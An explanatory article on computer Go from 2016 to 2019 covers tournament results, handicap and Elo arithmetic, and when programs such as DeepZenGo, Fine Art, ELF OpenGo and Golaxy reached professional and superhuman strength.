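# Computer Go tournaments from 2016 to 2019 and the spread of superhuman play

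## Go strength, AlphaGo's dates and the events of 2016 to 2019

Computer Go is the branch of computer science concerned with programs that play Go, a two-player board game that began in China thousands of years ago. Until 2015 no program could beat a professional player without a head start. AlphaGo is a program from DeepMind, a London company that is part of Google's parent company, Alphabet. Between October 2015 and May 2017 it beat the European champion Fan Hui, then Lee Sedol of South Korea, one of the great players of his generation, and then Ke Jie of China, the world number one.

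DeepMind never entered AlphaGo in an open tournament, meaning one that accepts programs from any team. Other teams' programs met at ten main events between March 2016 and December 2019, and several also played human professionals. Those games are the main public record of when and in what order these programs reached and then surpassed professional strength, and of how much they differed in strength. The games are few, and the programs often ran on unequal hardware. Interpreting the results takes some knowledge of how Go players measure strength.

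### Scoring, komi and handicap stones

Black and White take turns placing stones on the intersections of a 19-by-19 grid, and Black goes first. Stones stay where they are unless captured. A player captures a stone, or a connected group, by occupying every empty point next to it. The player who controls more of the board wins. Under Chinese rules, a player's score is their stones on the board plus the empty points they surround. Under Japanese rules, it is the surrounded points plus captured stones. The winner is nearly always the same under both. A game ends when both players pass or one resigns. Game records give results in a short form such as B+R (Black won by resignation) or W+0.5 (White won by half a point).

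Black moves first, which is an advantage, so White receives extra points called komi, usually 6.5 under Japanese rules and 7.5 under Chinese rules. The half point rules out ties. An even game is one with komi and no other head start. Hiroshi Yamashita, who wrote the Go program Aya, posted the record of an even game between two programs to a mailing list (Yamashita, 2018, *Tencent World AI Weiqi Competition will be held in June*). The record lists Chinese rules, a komi of 7.5, and 40 minutes for each side followed by ten periods of 30 seconds.

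A clearly weaker player takes Black and places two or more handicap stones before White's first move. White then gets half a point of komi or none. Komi also gives a rough value for these stones. Moving first puts Black half a move ahead on average, so if about 7 points fairly compensates for that, a whole extra move at the start is worth about 14. By this estimate, a player who takes White without komi gives up about half a stone.

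In March 2014, Yoda Norimoto, a professional of the top rank, gave four stones to Crazy Stone, then one of the two or three strongest programs, and received 0.5 komi. According to the University of Alberta's *Densei-sen, Chofu, Japan 2014*, Crazy Stone led by 10 points on the board after move 203, lost 7 of them by playing inside its own territory, and won by 2.5. Programs of this kind pick the move with the best chance of winning, regardless of the margin, so a small margin in a program's favour is weak evidence of a close game. One exception is Golaxy, a Chinese program of 2018. Its team wrote in the Igo & Shogi Channel's *Golaxy Brief Introduction* that it weighs both points and winning chances so that it does not give up points when far ahead.

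Time limits matter too. *Densei matches*, a page of game records at CWI, the Dutch national institute for mathematics and computer science, covers the yearly exhibition games between the best Japanese tournament programs and a professional. Most of these games allowed 30 minutes a side and then 30 seconds a move. Professional title games are far longer. Power (2019), in *The Power Report*, reports one that lasted from 9 a.m. to 6:19 p.m. and others that ran over two days. A professional who loses at 30 seconds a move might have done better with a day to think, so results from fast games should be treated with some care.

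### Dan ranks and the Elo formula

Amateur ranks count down from about 30-kyu for a beginner to 1-kyu, then up from 1-dan to about 7-dan. One amateur rank corresponds to roughly one handicap stone. Professionals have a separate scale from 1-dan to 9-dan, often written 1p to 9p, with steps much smaller than a stone.

Professional associations promote players for their results and do not demote them, so a 9-dan may be the reigning world champion or someone who held titles thirty years ago. A rank can also understate a player's strength. In 2019 Shibano Toramaru, aged 19 and still 8-dan, took the Japanese Meijin title from the 9-dan Cho U by four games to one, and Power reports that the win brought his promotion. The significance of beating a 9-dan therefore depends on which 9-dan it was.

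Handicap stones are too coarse a measure for two programs of similar strength. The usual tool for those is the Elo system, which the physicist Arpad Elo devised for chess. Each player has a rating, and only the difference d between two ratings carries meaning. The expected score E of the player with the higher rating, counting a win as 1 and a loss as 0, is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Ties almost never occur in even games of Go, so E is the chance of winning. For a difference of 200 points, −d/400 is −0.5, 10 to that power is 0.316, and E is 1/1.316, or 0.76. The stronger player should therefore win about 76 games in 100. With a difference of 100 points, the stronger player should win about 64 in 100.

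Rearranging the formula gives a rating difference from a match result, d = 400 × log10(E/(1 − E)). If one side wins every game, E is 1 and d has no finite value, so a clean sweep gives only a lower limit on the difference, and that limit is low if the sweep is short.

Elo also assumes that strength is a single number, so that if we know how A does against B and B against C, we can work out how A does against C. This does not always hold for Go programs. *Spatial Average Pooling for Computer Go* reports that two strong programs of 2018, Facebook's ELF OpenGo and the open-source Leela Zero, would sometimes start a ladder (a forced zigzag chase across the board) that did not work, and lose the game because of it. An opponent that steers games into ladders would do better against them than its rating predicts.

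### How the engines worked

Nearly all the strong programs of the period combined a neural network with a tree search. For a given position, the network produces a short list of plausible moves, with a probability for each, and estimates how likely each side is to win. The search builds a tree of possible continuations. At each step it follows the moves that have looked best so far, with some preference for moves that the network rates highly and the search has rarely tried, until it reaches a position it has not seen. The network evaluates that position, and the search averages the result into every move on the path that led there. After thousands of steps, the program plays the move that the search has visited most. More time or faster hardware allows more steps, which usually improves play. Older programs had no such network for judging positions and estimated the winner by playing semi-random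 games to the end, hence the name Monte Carlo tree search. *Trends and Observations in Computer Go* treats neural networks as a second jump in the programs' strength, and better reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from its own games, as the last jump, which took them past the best humans.

Training such a network takes far more computing power than using it. *Spatial Average Pooling for Computer Go* puts the training of ELF OpenGo at two weeks on 2,000 GPUs (graphics processors), while the finished program ran on one. Training produces a file of numbers, the network weights. Anyone who has the file can load it into another program, and this did happen. When ELF appeared on the entry list of a 2018 tournament, a regular on the forum Life in 19x19 wondered whether it would be Facebook's own program or ELF's weights running inside Leela Zero, and thought Facebook's program would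 probably be a fair bit stronger.

A program's name on a results list therefore doesn't fully describe what played. Below, "engine" means a program together with the network and hardware it ran on at a given event. Hardware varied a good deal. In a reply to Yamashita's post about the 2018 Tencent competition, Kyle Biedermann wrote that Leela Zero ran on six graphics cards and ELF on one. For Fine Art, the Tencent program that won that stage, he had only a rumour about the size of its network.

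### AlphaGo's dates

AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, a 2-dan professional, by five games to none in October 2015. DeepMind kept the match private until 27 January 2016, when it announced the result along with a paper in *Nature* (Brueck, 2016, *Google’s AI Has Defeated a World-Class Chinese “Go” Player*). For other teams, usually only the public date is known, so January 2016 is the fairer date to compare with theirs. AlphaGo was much stronger than earlier programs, the best of which had reached about amateur 5-dan, according to the AlphaGo entry hosted by O'Reilly.

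From 9 to 15 March 2016, AlphaGo played Lee Sedol in Seoul and won by four games to one, losing the fourth. No program had beaten a 9-dan without a handicap before. The Korea Baduk Association, the country's professional body, gave AlphaGo an honorary 9-dan rank.

Around New Year 2017, an unidentified player using the names Magister and Master won 60 fast games in a row on two Asian Go servers, many against leading professionals. On 4 January Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, posted on Twitter that the player was a new version of AlphaGo. Fortune (2017) reported the post and DeepMind's promise of games in more official venues.

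Ke Jie, then 19, played AlphaGo in Wuzhen, China, in May 2017 and lost all three games. The second loss, on 25 May, settled the match, as Fortune's *Google’s AlphaGo Just Beat the Top Chinese Go Master Again* (2017) noted. DeepMind retired the program on 27 May. Google's *AlphaGo’s next move* (2017) describes the event as "the highest possible pinnacle for AlphaGo as a competitive program". The American Go E-Journal reported that DeepMind would publish 50 games AlphaGo had played against itself and a further paper on its design, but had no plans to release the program widely. A paper published in October 2017 described AlphaGo Zero, a version that learned only by playing against itself. AlphaGo Zero never played a public match.

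Two of the ten open events took place while AlphaGo was still active. One of them, the 9th UEC Cup in Tokyo, began four days after the last game against Lee. The other eight came after AlphaGo's retirement. AlphaGo played in none of the ten. It is missing from the final standings that the Igo & Shogi Channel, a Japanese broadcaster, published for its 2017 tournament. It is also missing from the entry lists for Ordos in kris (2017), *The 1st World AI Go Open 2017*, for Fuzhou in Vargo (2018), *A good chance to see LZ vs FineArt*, and for the Tencent competition in Yamashita's post. Because AlphaGo never played the tournament programs, the only public way to compare them is through the humans that both sides played. The time between one of AlphaGo's results and a later program's equivalent result gives little indication of which program would have won.

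### The ten events

Nine programs finished first or second at these events, if Zen and its neural-network successor DeepZenGo count as one. They are a mix of company projects, university work and the efforts of individuals:

- Zen and DeepZenGo came from a Japanese team.
- Darkforest was a Facebook research program.
- Fine Art, whose Chinese name is Jueyi, belongs to Tencent, the Chinese internet company.
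- PhoenixGo is Tencent's too. TechNode (2018) describes how engineers at WeChat, the company's messaging service, trained it on spare server capacity.
- CGI came from National Chiao Tung University in Taiwan.
- Golaxy is the work of Beijing Thinker Technology, under Jin Xing.
- AQ was written by Yu Yamaguchi, and Rn by Kensuke Matsuzaki, both in Japan.
- AQZ, also Japanese, appeared elsewhere in 2019 as Globis-AQZ.

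| Date | Event | Place | Winner | Runner-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19–20 March 2016 | 9th UEC Cup | Chōfu, Tokyo | Zen | Darkforest |
| 18–19 March 2017 | 10th UEC Cup | Chōfu, Tokyo | Fine Art | DeepZenGo |
| 16–17 August 2017 | 1st World AI Go Open | Ordos, China | DeepZenGo | CGI |
| 9–10 December 2017 | AI Ryusei 2017 | Akihabara, Tokyo | Fine Art | DeepZenGo |
| 27–28 April 2018 | World AI Go Tournament | Fuzhou, China | PhoenixGo | Fine Art |
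| 23 June–31 July 2018 | Tencent World AI Weiqi Competition | FoxGo server (second stage) | Fine Art | Golaxy |
| 13–15 August 2018 | 2nd World AI Go Open | Nanning, China | Golaxy | AQ |
| 15–16 December 2018 | AI Ryusei 2018 | Nihon Ki-in, Tokyo | Golaxy | Rn |
| 21–25 August 2019 | 3rd World AI Open | Rizhao, China | Fine Art | Golaxy |
| 14–15 December 2019 | 11th UEC Cup | Tokyo | Golaxy | AQZ |

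The UEC Cup is named after its host, the University of Electro-Communications. It lapsed after the 2017 edition and returned in 2019, and the AI Ryusei filled the gap. CWI's records confirm the dates and finalists of the 2016 and 2017 cups. The AI Ryusei results come from the organiser, on the 2017 page and in the Igo & Shogi Channel's *AI RYUSEI 2018* (2018). The venues come from Power and from Yamashita's *AI Ryusei 2018 result* (2018).

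The Chinese events have similar names and are easy to confuse. The Ordos, Nanning and Rizhao events form one series, which Power treats as three editions of the same tournament. The International Go Federation's *2017 CITIC Securities Cup, the 1st World AI Go Open* (2017) gives the dates for Ordos, and Gong and Guo give the result in *China comes second in first World AI Go Open*. Fuzhou was a separate event. *PhoenixGo* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018), Tencent's own description of its program, claims the Fuzhou title, and *Spatial Average Pooling for Computer Go* also reports that PhoenixGo beat Fine Art there. However, the exact dates and the pairing in the final come from the forum thread that Vargo started.

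The Tencent competition took place in 2018, but the title of a widely read forum thread, Bonobo, *“Tencent World AI Weiqi Competition” June 23 + 24, 2017*, puts it a year too early. Yamashita's announcement and results are dated June 2018, and the game database Go4Go dates the seventh game of the final to 31 July 2018. The competition could not have taken place in 2017 because Golaxy reached the final, and Sixth Tone (2018) dates Golaxy's launch to 12 April 2018. Go4Go also mislabels the Nanning final, listing the fourth game, played on 14 August 2018, under the World AI Open and the fifth, played a day later by the same two programs, under a second Tencent tournament. The Golaxy team's account and a contemporary forum report, Uberdude (2018), *2nd World AI Open Tournament*, both indicate that these games belong to the Nanning final.

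The last row has the weakest evidence because the finalists of the 11th UEC Cup come from a secondary list of the cup's past winners, with no game records or organiser's page to check them against.

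## Professional level, from handicap games to even games

An engine is at professional level if it wins at least about half of its even games against certified professionals at tournament time limits. Applying this definition means deciding which professionals count, what time limits to accept, and how many games are enough.

The first decision matters because certified professionals differ greatly in strength. Suppose an engine wins one game in three against the holder of a major title. The Elo formula gives 400 × log10((1/3)/(2/3)), or about −120, so the engine is some 120 points weaker than the title holder. It would break even with a professional of the same rating, and many professionals are probably weaker still. The same engine could therefore fail the test against one professional and pass it against another. Here "professional level" means level with a typical professional, and "title-holder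 level" means winning about half of even games against players who currently win major titles.

Fast games favour the engine, so a win in a three-hour game is better evidence than a win in a half-hour game.

Most of the public evidence consists of single games and three-game matches, which are too few to estimate a win rate precisely. If the true rate is p, the standard error after n games is √(p(1−p)/n). For p = 0.5 that is 29 percentage points after three games and 5 after a hundred, so it takes around a hundred games to tell an engine that wins 50% from one that wins 40%.

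### The Densei-sen games, 2008 to 2017

The longest run of comparable games comes from the exhibition matches held after each UEC Cup, in which one or two of the leading programs played a professional. The matches began in 2008 and took the name Densei-sen ("electric sage match") in 2013.

| Year | Professional | Handicap | Programs that won | Programs that lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | Aoba Kaori (4-dan) | 7 stones | Crazy Stone | none |
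| 2009 | Aoba Kaori and a 9-dan | 6 stones | none | Zen, KCC Go |
| 2010 | Aoba Kaori and a 9-dan | 6 stones | Zen | Fuego |
| 2011 | Kobayashi Chizu (5-dan) and a 9-dan | 6 stones | Zen | Erica |
| 2013 | Ishida Yoshio (9-dan) | 4 stones | Crazy Stone | Zen |
| 2014 | Yoda Norimoto (9-dan) | 4 stones | Crazy Stone | Zen |
| 2015 | Cho Chikun (9-dan) | 4 and 3 stones | DolBaram (4 stones) | Crazy Stone (3 stones) |
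| 2016 | Kobayashi Koichi (9-dan) | 3 stones | Zen | Darkforest |
| 2017 | Ichiriki Ryo (7-dan) | none | Fine Art, DeepZenGo | none |

The programs won three of the seven games up to 2011 and four of the eight from 2013 to 2016. Power describes the second period as "50-50". The handicaps were therefore about right, so the handicap in a given year measures the programs' strength better than who won. The best programs needed six or seven stones in 2008 and three in 2016, a gain of roughly half a stone a year. The true gain was probably larger, because the opponents from 2008 to 2011 included 4-dan and 5-dan professionals, while those from 2013 to 2016 were all 9-dans who had won many titles.

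The 2016 games took place on 23 March, eight days after AlphaGo's last game against Lee Sedol. Kobayashi had been one of Japan's dominant players in earlier decades. He was past his best but still active, and that July he won the Master's Cup, a tournament for veterans. American Go E-Journal's *Columns* counts it as his 60th title. Darkforest and Zen each took three stones. Darkforest resigned after 231 moves, and Zen won by 4.5 points. Uberdude (2016), in *Darkforest and Zen 3 stones vs Kobayashi Koichi 9p*, followed Zen's game live and put its lead at about 10 points in the middle of the game. He thought the result roughly continued the pace of the previous few years. He noted that Zen, Darkforest and Crazy Stone had all added neural networks for choosing moves, but believed that none of them yet had a value network like AlphaGo's, which estimates who is winning.

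A year later the organisers dropped the handicap, and Ichiriki lost to both DeepZenGo and Fine Art on 26 March 2017. He was stronger than his 7-dan rank suggested. In September 2016 he had beaten Lee Sedol by half a point in an international team event, which American Go E-Journal's *Columns* (2016) calls probably the biggest win of his career. Eight days before he faced the programs, he won the Grand Champion tournament, which is open only to the previous year's title winners. DeepZenGo, playing White, won by resignation after 162 moves, with 30 minutes a side and then 30 seconds a move. Fine Art, playing Black, won by resignation after 157 moves, with 60 minutes a side and then 60 seconds a move.

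Neither game seems to have been close. In the forum thread *Ichiriki Ryo 7p will play against bots JueYi and DeepZenGo* (pookpooi, 2017), one observer wrote that DeepZenGo won comfortably by trading groups, which kept the game away from the complicated fighting that Ichiriki was good at. According to Power, Fine Art could have won a capturing race and finished far ahead, but it played a small endgame move that was enough to win. The games are limited as evidence because Ichiriki played both on the same day, starting at 10:30 and 14:30, and even the longer time limit was short by the standards of professional title matches.

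### What a win with three stones shows

A three-stone handicap is worth about two and a half stones. Black also moves first in an even game, so the handicap gives Black only two extra moves, and White receives no komi. At about 14 points for a move and 7 for komi, that comes to about 35 points.

For comparison, the holders of Japan's professional and amateur Honinbo titles used to play each other once a year, adjusting the handicap by a quarter of a stone each time. Nihon Ki-in's *Kono Rin wins Tengen title* reports that the amateur won the 2005 game after receiving two stones and 6.5 points of komi, which is about 27 points by the same arithmetic. Zen's handicap in 2016 was therefore about half a stone larger than that of one of Japan's best amateurs, and its opponent was a 9-dan well past his peak, while the amateur faced a reigning title holder. In March 2016 Zen was probably about as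 strong as a very good amateur.

This is still an inference from one game. A far stronger program would also have beaten Kobayashi with three stones, so the win puts only a lower limit on Zen's strength. The 4.5-point margin adds little, because Zen may have given points back once it was safely ahead, as Crazy Stone did in 2014. Similarly, Darkforest's loss puts only a weak upper limit on its strength.

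Handicap stones also don't convert into Elo points at a fixed rate. An extra stone changes the result more often between strong players than between weak ones, because strong players lose fewer points through mistakes. Professionals often win or lose by a few points, so a program that really needed a 35-point head start against Kobayashi would lose almost every even game to him.

### DeepZenGo's games at two and three hours

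DeepZenGo, developed by Yoji Ojima and Hideki Kato, was the first of the tournament programs to play long, public, even games against leading professionals. In September 2016 it had reached 9-dan, the top rank, on the online Go server KGS. Cho Chikun then agreed to a three-game match in November. In *The second Go Denou-sen match, Cho Chihun vs DeepZenGo* (2016), the Nihon Ki-in, Japan's main professional association, listed the terms as even games, Japanese rules, a komi of 6.5, and two hours a side followed by three periods of 60 seconds. It also described DeepZenGo as the second-best program in the world.

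Cho was widely considered the best player in the world in the 1980s. By 2016 he was no longer the best in Japan, though the European Go Federation's *Cho Chikun 9p defeats AI DeepZen by 2-1* (2016) describes him as still playing at a top professional level. DeepZenGo ran on a single machine with two Xeon processors, with 44 cores in total, and four Titan X graphics cards, according to trout's *Cho Chihoon vs AI(DeepZenGo)*.

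Cho won the first and third games and lost the second. Michael Redmond, an American 9-dan who commented on the match, wrote of the first game that "Zen played a pro level opening and middle game, but lost in the endgame". According to American Go E-Journal's *Computer Go/AI* (2016), both players made mistakes in the final fight of the second game, and one of Cho's groups died.

The World Go Championship, a round robin between DeepZenGo and three professionals, followed in March 2017. According to Nihon Ki-in, each side had three hours, and the games were again even, with Japanese rules and a komi of 6.5. Park Junghwan was Korea's number one player, Mi Yuting had won the Chinese qualifier, and Iyama Yuta held six of Japan's major titles. DeepZenGo lost to Mi and Park, then beat Iyama. *World Go Championship 2017* lists Park first with three wins, Mi with two, DeepZenGo with one and Iyama with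 none.

| Date | Opponent | Time for each side | DeepZenGo's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 November 2016 | Cho Chikun | 2 hours | lost |
| 20 November 2016 | Cho Chikun | 2 hours | won |
| 23 November 2016 | Cho Chikun | 2 hours | lost |
| 21 March 2017 | Mi Yuting | 3 hours | lost |
| 22 March 2017 | Park Junghwan | 3 hours | lost |
| 23 March 2017 | Iyama Yuta | 3 hours | won |
| 24 March 2018 | Mi Yuting | 3 hours | lost |
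| 1 April 2018 | Park Junghwan | 3 hours | won |
| 7 April 2018 | Cho Chikun | 3 hours | won |

The two losses in March 2017 had partly technical causes, which Kato explained on a mailing list for Go programmers. Morawiecki wrote in *Zen lost to Mi Yu Ting* (2017) that at one stage in the endgame against Mi, DeepZenGo displayed an 84% chance of winning when it was already two or three points behind. Kato replied that he and Ojima had trained the value network on Chinese rules with a komi of 7.5. DeepZenGo played White in this game and received only 6.5, so its estimate in a close position was too optimistic by about a point. The team had known about the problem but put off fixing it because they expected few games to be so close. The komi probably doesn't fully explain the misjudgment, since it accounts for only about one of the two or three points.

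For the game against Park, Kato set the program's komi to 5.5, which made it aim for a slightly larger lead. He reported that this worked, but DeepZenGo lost anyway. The program had judged three black stones near the centre to be dead when White could not capture them. Once the search found the mistake, DeepZenGo played several bad moves that only postponed the loss, a fault known as the horizon effect. The network also misjudged a white group as alive in seki, a standoff in which neither player can capture the other's stones without losing their own.

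Kato later reran DeepZenGo on the position before the first bad move. With two minutes of search, it always chose a normal move. One possible explanation, he suspected, was that the much larger search tree in the real game had led the engine to a position that the network wrongly evaluated as a sure win. If so, the longer time limit made the engine play worse here.

In the same discussion, Ingo Althöfer pointed out that AlphaGo's matches against Fan Hui and Lee Sedol had used Chinese rules. DeepZenGo might have done better against these three opponents under the rules it was trained for. Its losses still count under the definition of professional level, because professionals in Japan and Korea play under Japanese-style rules and an engine at that level should be able to do the same.

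In 2018 DeepZenGo's sponsor, the Japanese media company Dwango, arranged three farewell games. Dwango's official rules, *囲碁電王戦 FINAL 対局ルール*, specify even games with three hours a side. DeepZenGo's loss to Mi resembled its earlier losses. In *DeepZenGo to retire?*, macelee wrote that it played an excellent opening, after which other programs estimated Mi's chance of winning at only about 20%, but then played a poor endgame and lost a ko fight (a repeated exchange of captures, in which each side needs threats elsewhere on the board). Against Park, DeepZenGo was about 15 points ahead when he resigned. It beat Cho in under 100 moves.

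### When DeepZenGo reached professional level

The case for November 2016 rests on Cho's standing. DeepZenGo's one win in three games against him corresponds to a rating about 120 Elo points below his, and he was still well above a typical professional. At that rating, DeepZenGo would already have broken even with many professionals. But the 95% interval for its true win rate runs from about 1% to 91%, so the Elo figure is very weak evidence by itself. Redmond's assessment of the opening and middle game is better evidence, and it suggests that DeepZenGo was playing most of the game at professional strength and losing in one phase of it.

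By the end of March 2017 there was much better evidence of professional-level play. Within four days, DeepZenGo had beaten the strongest player in Japan in a three-hour game and Ichiriki in a half-hour game. Morawiecki reported that Redmond now put it at top professional level, particularly in the opening and middle game. Power described both DeepZenGo and Fine Art as top professional level.

DeepZenGo won two more games soon afterwards. On 29 April it beat Fujisawa Rina, holder of the Women's Honinbo title, in an exhibition game (Power, 2017, *The Power Report (3)*). Fujisawa had beaten the reigning Meijin, Takao Shinji, the month before. At the European Go Congress that summer, where guest professionals played against programs, DeepZenGo beat Ohashi Hirofumi, a 6-dan. The European Go Federation (2017) reported the result but not the time limits or hardware, and did not mention a handicap.

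If the games against Ichiriki, Fujisawa and Ohashi were all even, DeepZenGo won three out of three against professionals below the very top. An engine that won only 37% of such games would win all three about one time in twenty. This supports the view that DeepZenGo had reached professional level in the ordinary sense, and March 2017 is the safest date for it.

November 2016 remains possible, but the evidence for it is much weaker. Not every program had reached that level by then. At the same congress, Li Ting, a 1-dan professional, beat a program called LeelaX.

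Title-holder level is harder to date. DeepZenGo won one of three long games in November 2016, one of three in March 2017 and two of three in 2018. An engine that never changed could easily produce this sequence by luck, so it is weak evidence of improvement. Overall, DeepZenGo won four of nine games, which is compatible with a true win rate anywhere from about 14% to 79%. The 2018 win over Park is the best single piece of evidence, since he had beaten DeepZenGo a year earlier at the same time limit, but Mi beat it in both years.

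### How much one program gained in a year

The Densei-sen handicap fell from three stones to none between March 2016 and March 2017, after falling by about half a stone a year for eight years. Only Zen played in both years, so the drop does not show that programs improved by three stones in twelve months. Tencent's Fine Art, which beat Ichiriki in March 2017, was less than a year old and had no earlier result in the series. Its win reflects the arrival of a new entrant with large resources.

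Three stones may be too high an estimate even for Zen's gain. The handicap of 2016 was worth about two and a half stones, and Zen won that game, so it might have won with only two. Some of the gain may have come from hardware. Kato estimated that the version of March 2017 would be about one stone weaker on a gaming PC and two or three stones weaker on a laptop. At the UEC Cup that month it ran on a server with two Xeon processors and four Titan X cards, according to Uberdude in *Games from 10th UEC Cup*. Zen used the same class of machine against Cho in November 2016, so hardware probably explains little of any gain between that match and the UEC Cup. It could explain more of the gain since March 2016 if Zen played Kobayashi on a weaker machine.

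Three stones is probably too little. Ichiriki was winning tournaments against Japan's best active players in 2017, whereas Kobayashi was a veteran in 2016, so Zen faced a harder opponent as well as a smaller handicap. The scale also stops at zero, so when both programs won their even games, the organisers could not measure how much stronger than Ichiriki they were.

Before the Cho match, the forum member pookpooi separately estimated that the newest Zen, even without a graphics card, was two stones stronger than the commercial version of June 2016, which was itself two stones stronger than the one sold in 2013. These figures come from a single forum post and describe Zen on ordinary computers, but they suggest that software changes alone added about two stones in five months. With four graphics cards and a further four months of work, Zen plausibly gained around three stones in total between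 the two Densei-sen games, with an uncertainty of at least a stone either way.

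## Superhuman level and the records against the best professionals

An engine is at superhuman level if it wins nearly all its even games against the strongest professionals, or if it still wins after giving them a handicap. A reasonable threshold for "nearly all" is 90%, which corresponds to a lead of about 380 Elo points. DeepZenGo won four of nine long games, well below that threshold.

This definition contains two tests, the engine's win rate in even games and its ability to win while giving up stones, or at least komi. Many people also take "superhuman" to mean that no human can find a reliable way to beat the engine, which adds a third test, for weaknesses. An engine can pass one of these tests and fail another.

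A perfect record in even games doesn't show how much stronger the engine is, since a player one or four stones better than the world champion would win almost every time. Handicap games can measure the margin. But White begins a handicap game in a losing position, and an engine that has learned mainly from even games against itself has seen few such positions. Even an engine that outplays every professional in ordinary positions can badly misjudge a rare type of position.

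A few even games give only a rough estimate of an engine's true win rate. If an engine wins all of n games, the lower end of the 95% interval for that rate is 0.025^(1/n), which is 48% after five games and 83% after twenty. Reaching 90% takes about 35 straight wins. AlphaGo's 60 wins around New Year 2017 exceeded that number, though those games were fast.

### Records in even games

Tencent started thinking about Fine Art on 28 January 2016, when news of AlphaGo's match with Fan Hui reached China. The date comes from a timeline based on Tencent's news site, which a forum member copied into a thread where Uberdude discussed the 2017 UEC Cup. The first demo, on 4 March, played at about 5-kyu. Fine Art reached amateur 6-dan by the end of June, and in August it began playing under an alias on Fox, Tencent's Go server. It first beat a professional on 23 August.

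In November 2016 Fine Art won one game and lost one against Ke Jie, then won five and lost one against Park Junghwan. From 14 February 2017, according to the timeline, it won about 90% of its games against world and national champions. On 3 March it became the first player to hold the server's 10-dan rank, which required at least 18 wins in 20 recent games against strong 9-dan accounts. Ke Jie reached 10-dan later, after losing 13 games in a row to Fine Art. By 18 March Fine Art had won 388 games and lost 121.

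These were fast online games, and Tencent or fans reported the results. The overall win rate was 76%, but it covers months in which the engine kept improving, so it understates how strong Fine Art was by March 2017. The 13 straight wins overstate its strength, because a streak leaves out the losses before it. The 90% win rate is the most useful figure, but the timeline doesn't include the number of games behind it. If it is right, Fine Art reached the even-game threshold in fast games about a month before it beat Ichiriki in Tokyo.

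DeepZenGo had a similar run on Tygem, a Korean server, in October 2017. By forum members' count, it had won 134 of 144 even games by 25 October, with ten minutes a side followed by three periods of 30 seconds. Fans identified many of the opponents as professionals in a list matching usernames to players. Shenoute and moha discussed the losses as they happened in *DeepZenGo thread*, and Shenoute found no one who had beaten the engine twice in that run. Park Junghwan, playing as XIUZHI, lost three games and then won the fourth in 111 moves.

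DeepZenGo's 93% win rate on Tygem is high enough to pass the even-game test. But five months later Mi Yuting beat it in a three-hour game, and many of the professionals it played on Tygem were much weaker than Park and Mi. DeepZenGo was probably superhuman against a typical professional at ten minutes a side, and roughly level with title holders at three hours.

Facebook's ELF OpenGo has the best-documented record of the period. Tian and Zitnick (2018), in *Facebook Open Sources ELF OpenGo*, announced on 2 May 2018 that it had won all 14 games against four of the world's top 30 players. It ran on one GPU and took 50 seconds a move, while the humans had no time limit. The games used Chinese rules with a komi of 7.5.

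Nine months later, Tian, Ma and colleagues (2019) reported in *ELF OpenGo* the full count of 20 wins and no losses, with five games each against Kim Ji-seok, Shin Jin-seo, Park Yeong-hun and Choi Cheol-han, then ranked 3rd, 5th, 23rd and 30th in the world. A typical game took three to four hours, and the longest took more than six. The engine did not search during its opponents' turns. Facebook paid the players and offered a sizeable bonus for a win.

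These conditions remove the usual objection about fast games, but the sample is small. Twenty straight wins put the lower end of the confidence interval for the win rate at 83%, and only ten of the games were against players in the top five. The record also belongs to an experimental prototype that Facebook trained in April 2018 and could not reproduce, because its engineers changed the code during training. The final model was stronger and won 60% of its games against the prototype, according to Facebook (2019).

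Golaxy's most prominent win came on 27 April 2018 in Fuzhou, where it beat Ke Jie as Black in 145 moves. Sixth Tone's *Top Go Player Ke Jie Loses to Made-in-China AI* (2018) reported the game the same day and described Ke as the world's second-ranked player. According to the Golaxy team's own account, published by the Igo & Shogi Channel, the engine then won 40 of 41 games against other leading players, including Shi Yue, Jiang Weijie and Won Seong-jin. The account does not specify the time limits for those games or whether they had komi.

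HanDol, from the South Korean company NHN Entertainment, did not finish first or second at any of the ten tournaments, but in January 2019 it beat five of Korea's best professionals, according to a Yonhap report in The Korea Times. Even if all five games were played without a handicap, the lower end of the confidence interval for its win rate is only 48%, so HanDol might have been no stronger than those professionals.

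| Engine | Period | Terms | Won–lost | 95% interval for the win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine Art | to 18 March 2017 | Fox server, fast games | 388–121 | 72–80% |
| DeepZenGo | October 2017 | Tygem server, 10 minutes a side | 134–10 | 88–97% |
| ELF OpenGo | 2018 | no time limit for the humans | 20–0 | 83–100% |
| Golaxy | after 27 April 2018 | time limits and komi unknown | 40–1 | 87–100% |
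| HanDol | January 2019 | terms unknown | 5–0 | 48–100% |

None of these intervals lies wholly above 90%. They are also valid only if the games were a fair sample, which is doubtful where the engine's own team counted them. ELF OpenGo's record is small but is the strongest evidence of the five, because its opponents were identified, had time to think and played for money.

### Giving up komi

The smallest handicap an engine can give is to play White without komi, a loss of about 7 points, or half a stone. White would lose most such games against an equally strong player, since professional games are often won by a smaller margin.

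Golaxy played 30 games on these terms before it met Ke Jie, and won 28. Its opponents included Zhou Ruiyang, Fan Tingyu and Park Junghwan. Sixth Tone independently reported the same score, with all the games played within about two weeks of the engine's launch on 12 April, but did not mention komi. Only the Golaxy team reported the komi terms. If that is right, the interval for Golaxy's win rate is 78% to 99% with half a stone given away, which is better evidence of superhuman strength than the same score in even games.

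### Giving two stones

Two stones without komi are worth about 21 points by the arithmetic above (one and a half moves at 14 points each). Estimates published in 2026 are lower, at 17 to 18.5 points. Either way, the handicap is far larger than komi alone.

Fine Art gave handicaps on Fox as early as 2017. In the thread *FineArt playing on Fox with 2-4 Handicaps*, youngpro lists two accounts it used for these games, with win-loss records of 68–22 and 19–12. Another member doubted the story. The opponents were ranked 9-dan on the server, a level that strong amateurs can also reach.

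The evidence from January 2018 is better. The International Go Federation's *Two stones! Fine Art defeated Ke Jie 9P after giving two stones* reports that Tencent upgraded Fine Art on 10 January, and that it then won 30 of 34 games against professionals, giving two stones in every game. On 17 January it beat Ke Jie in 77 moves, and he conceded that an engine giving him two stones was as strong as he was. The page also quotes Aja Huang, who placed AlphaGo's stones in its matches, as saying that Master had beaten him in slow games after giving him four stones.

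The program won 30 of 34 games, and the confidence interval for its win rate runs from 73% to 97%. It won this often despite giving two stones, so the true gap in fast play was more than two stones. The page doesn't give time limits or name the professionals, but this record against any group of professionals passes the handicap test at online speeds.

Fine Art lost a public handicap game in November 2018, when the Chinese professional Li Qincheng beat it after taking two stones. In *Li Qincheng beats FineArt taking 2 stones in TWT* (2018), a forum member pointed out that Black still had to give 7.5 points of komi. That left Li with a head start of about 13 points, or one move, which was a smaller handicap than Ke Jie had received.

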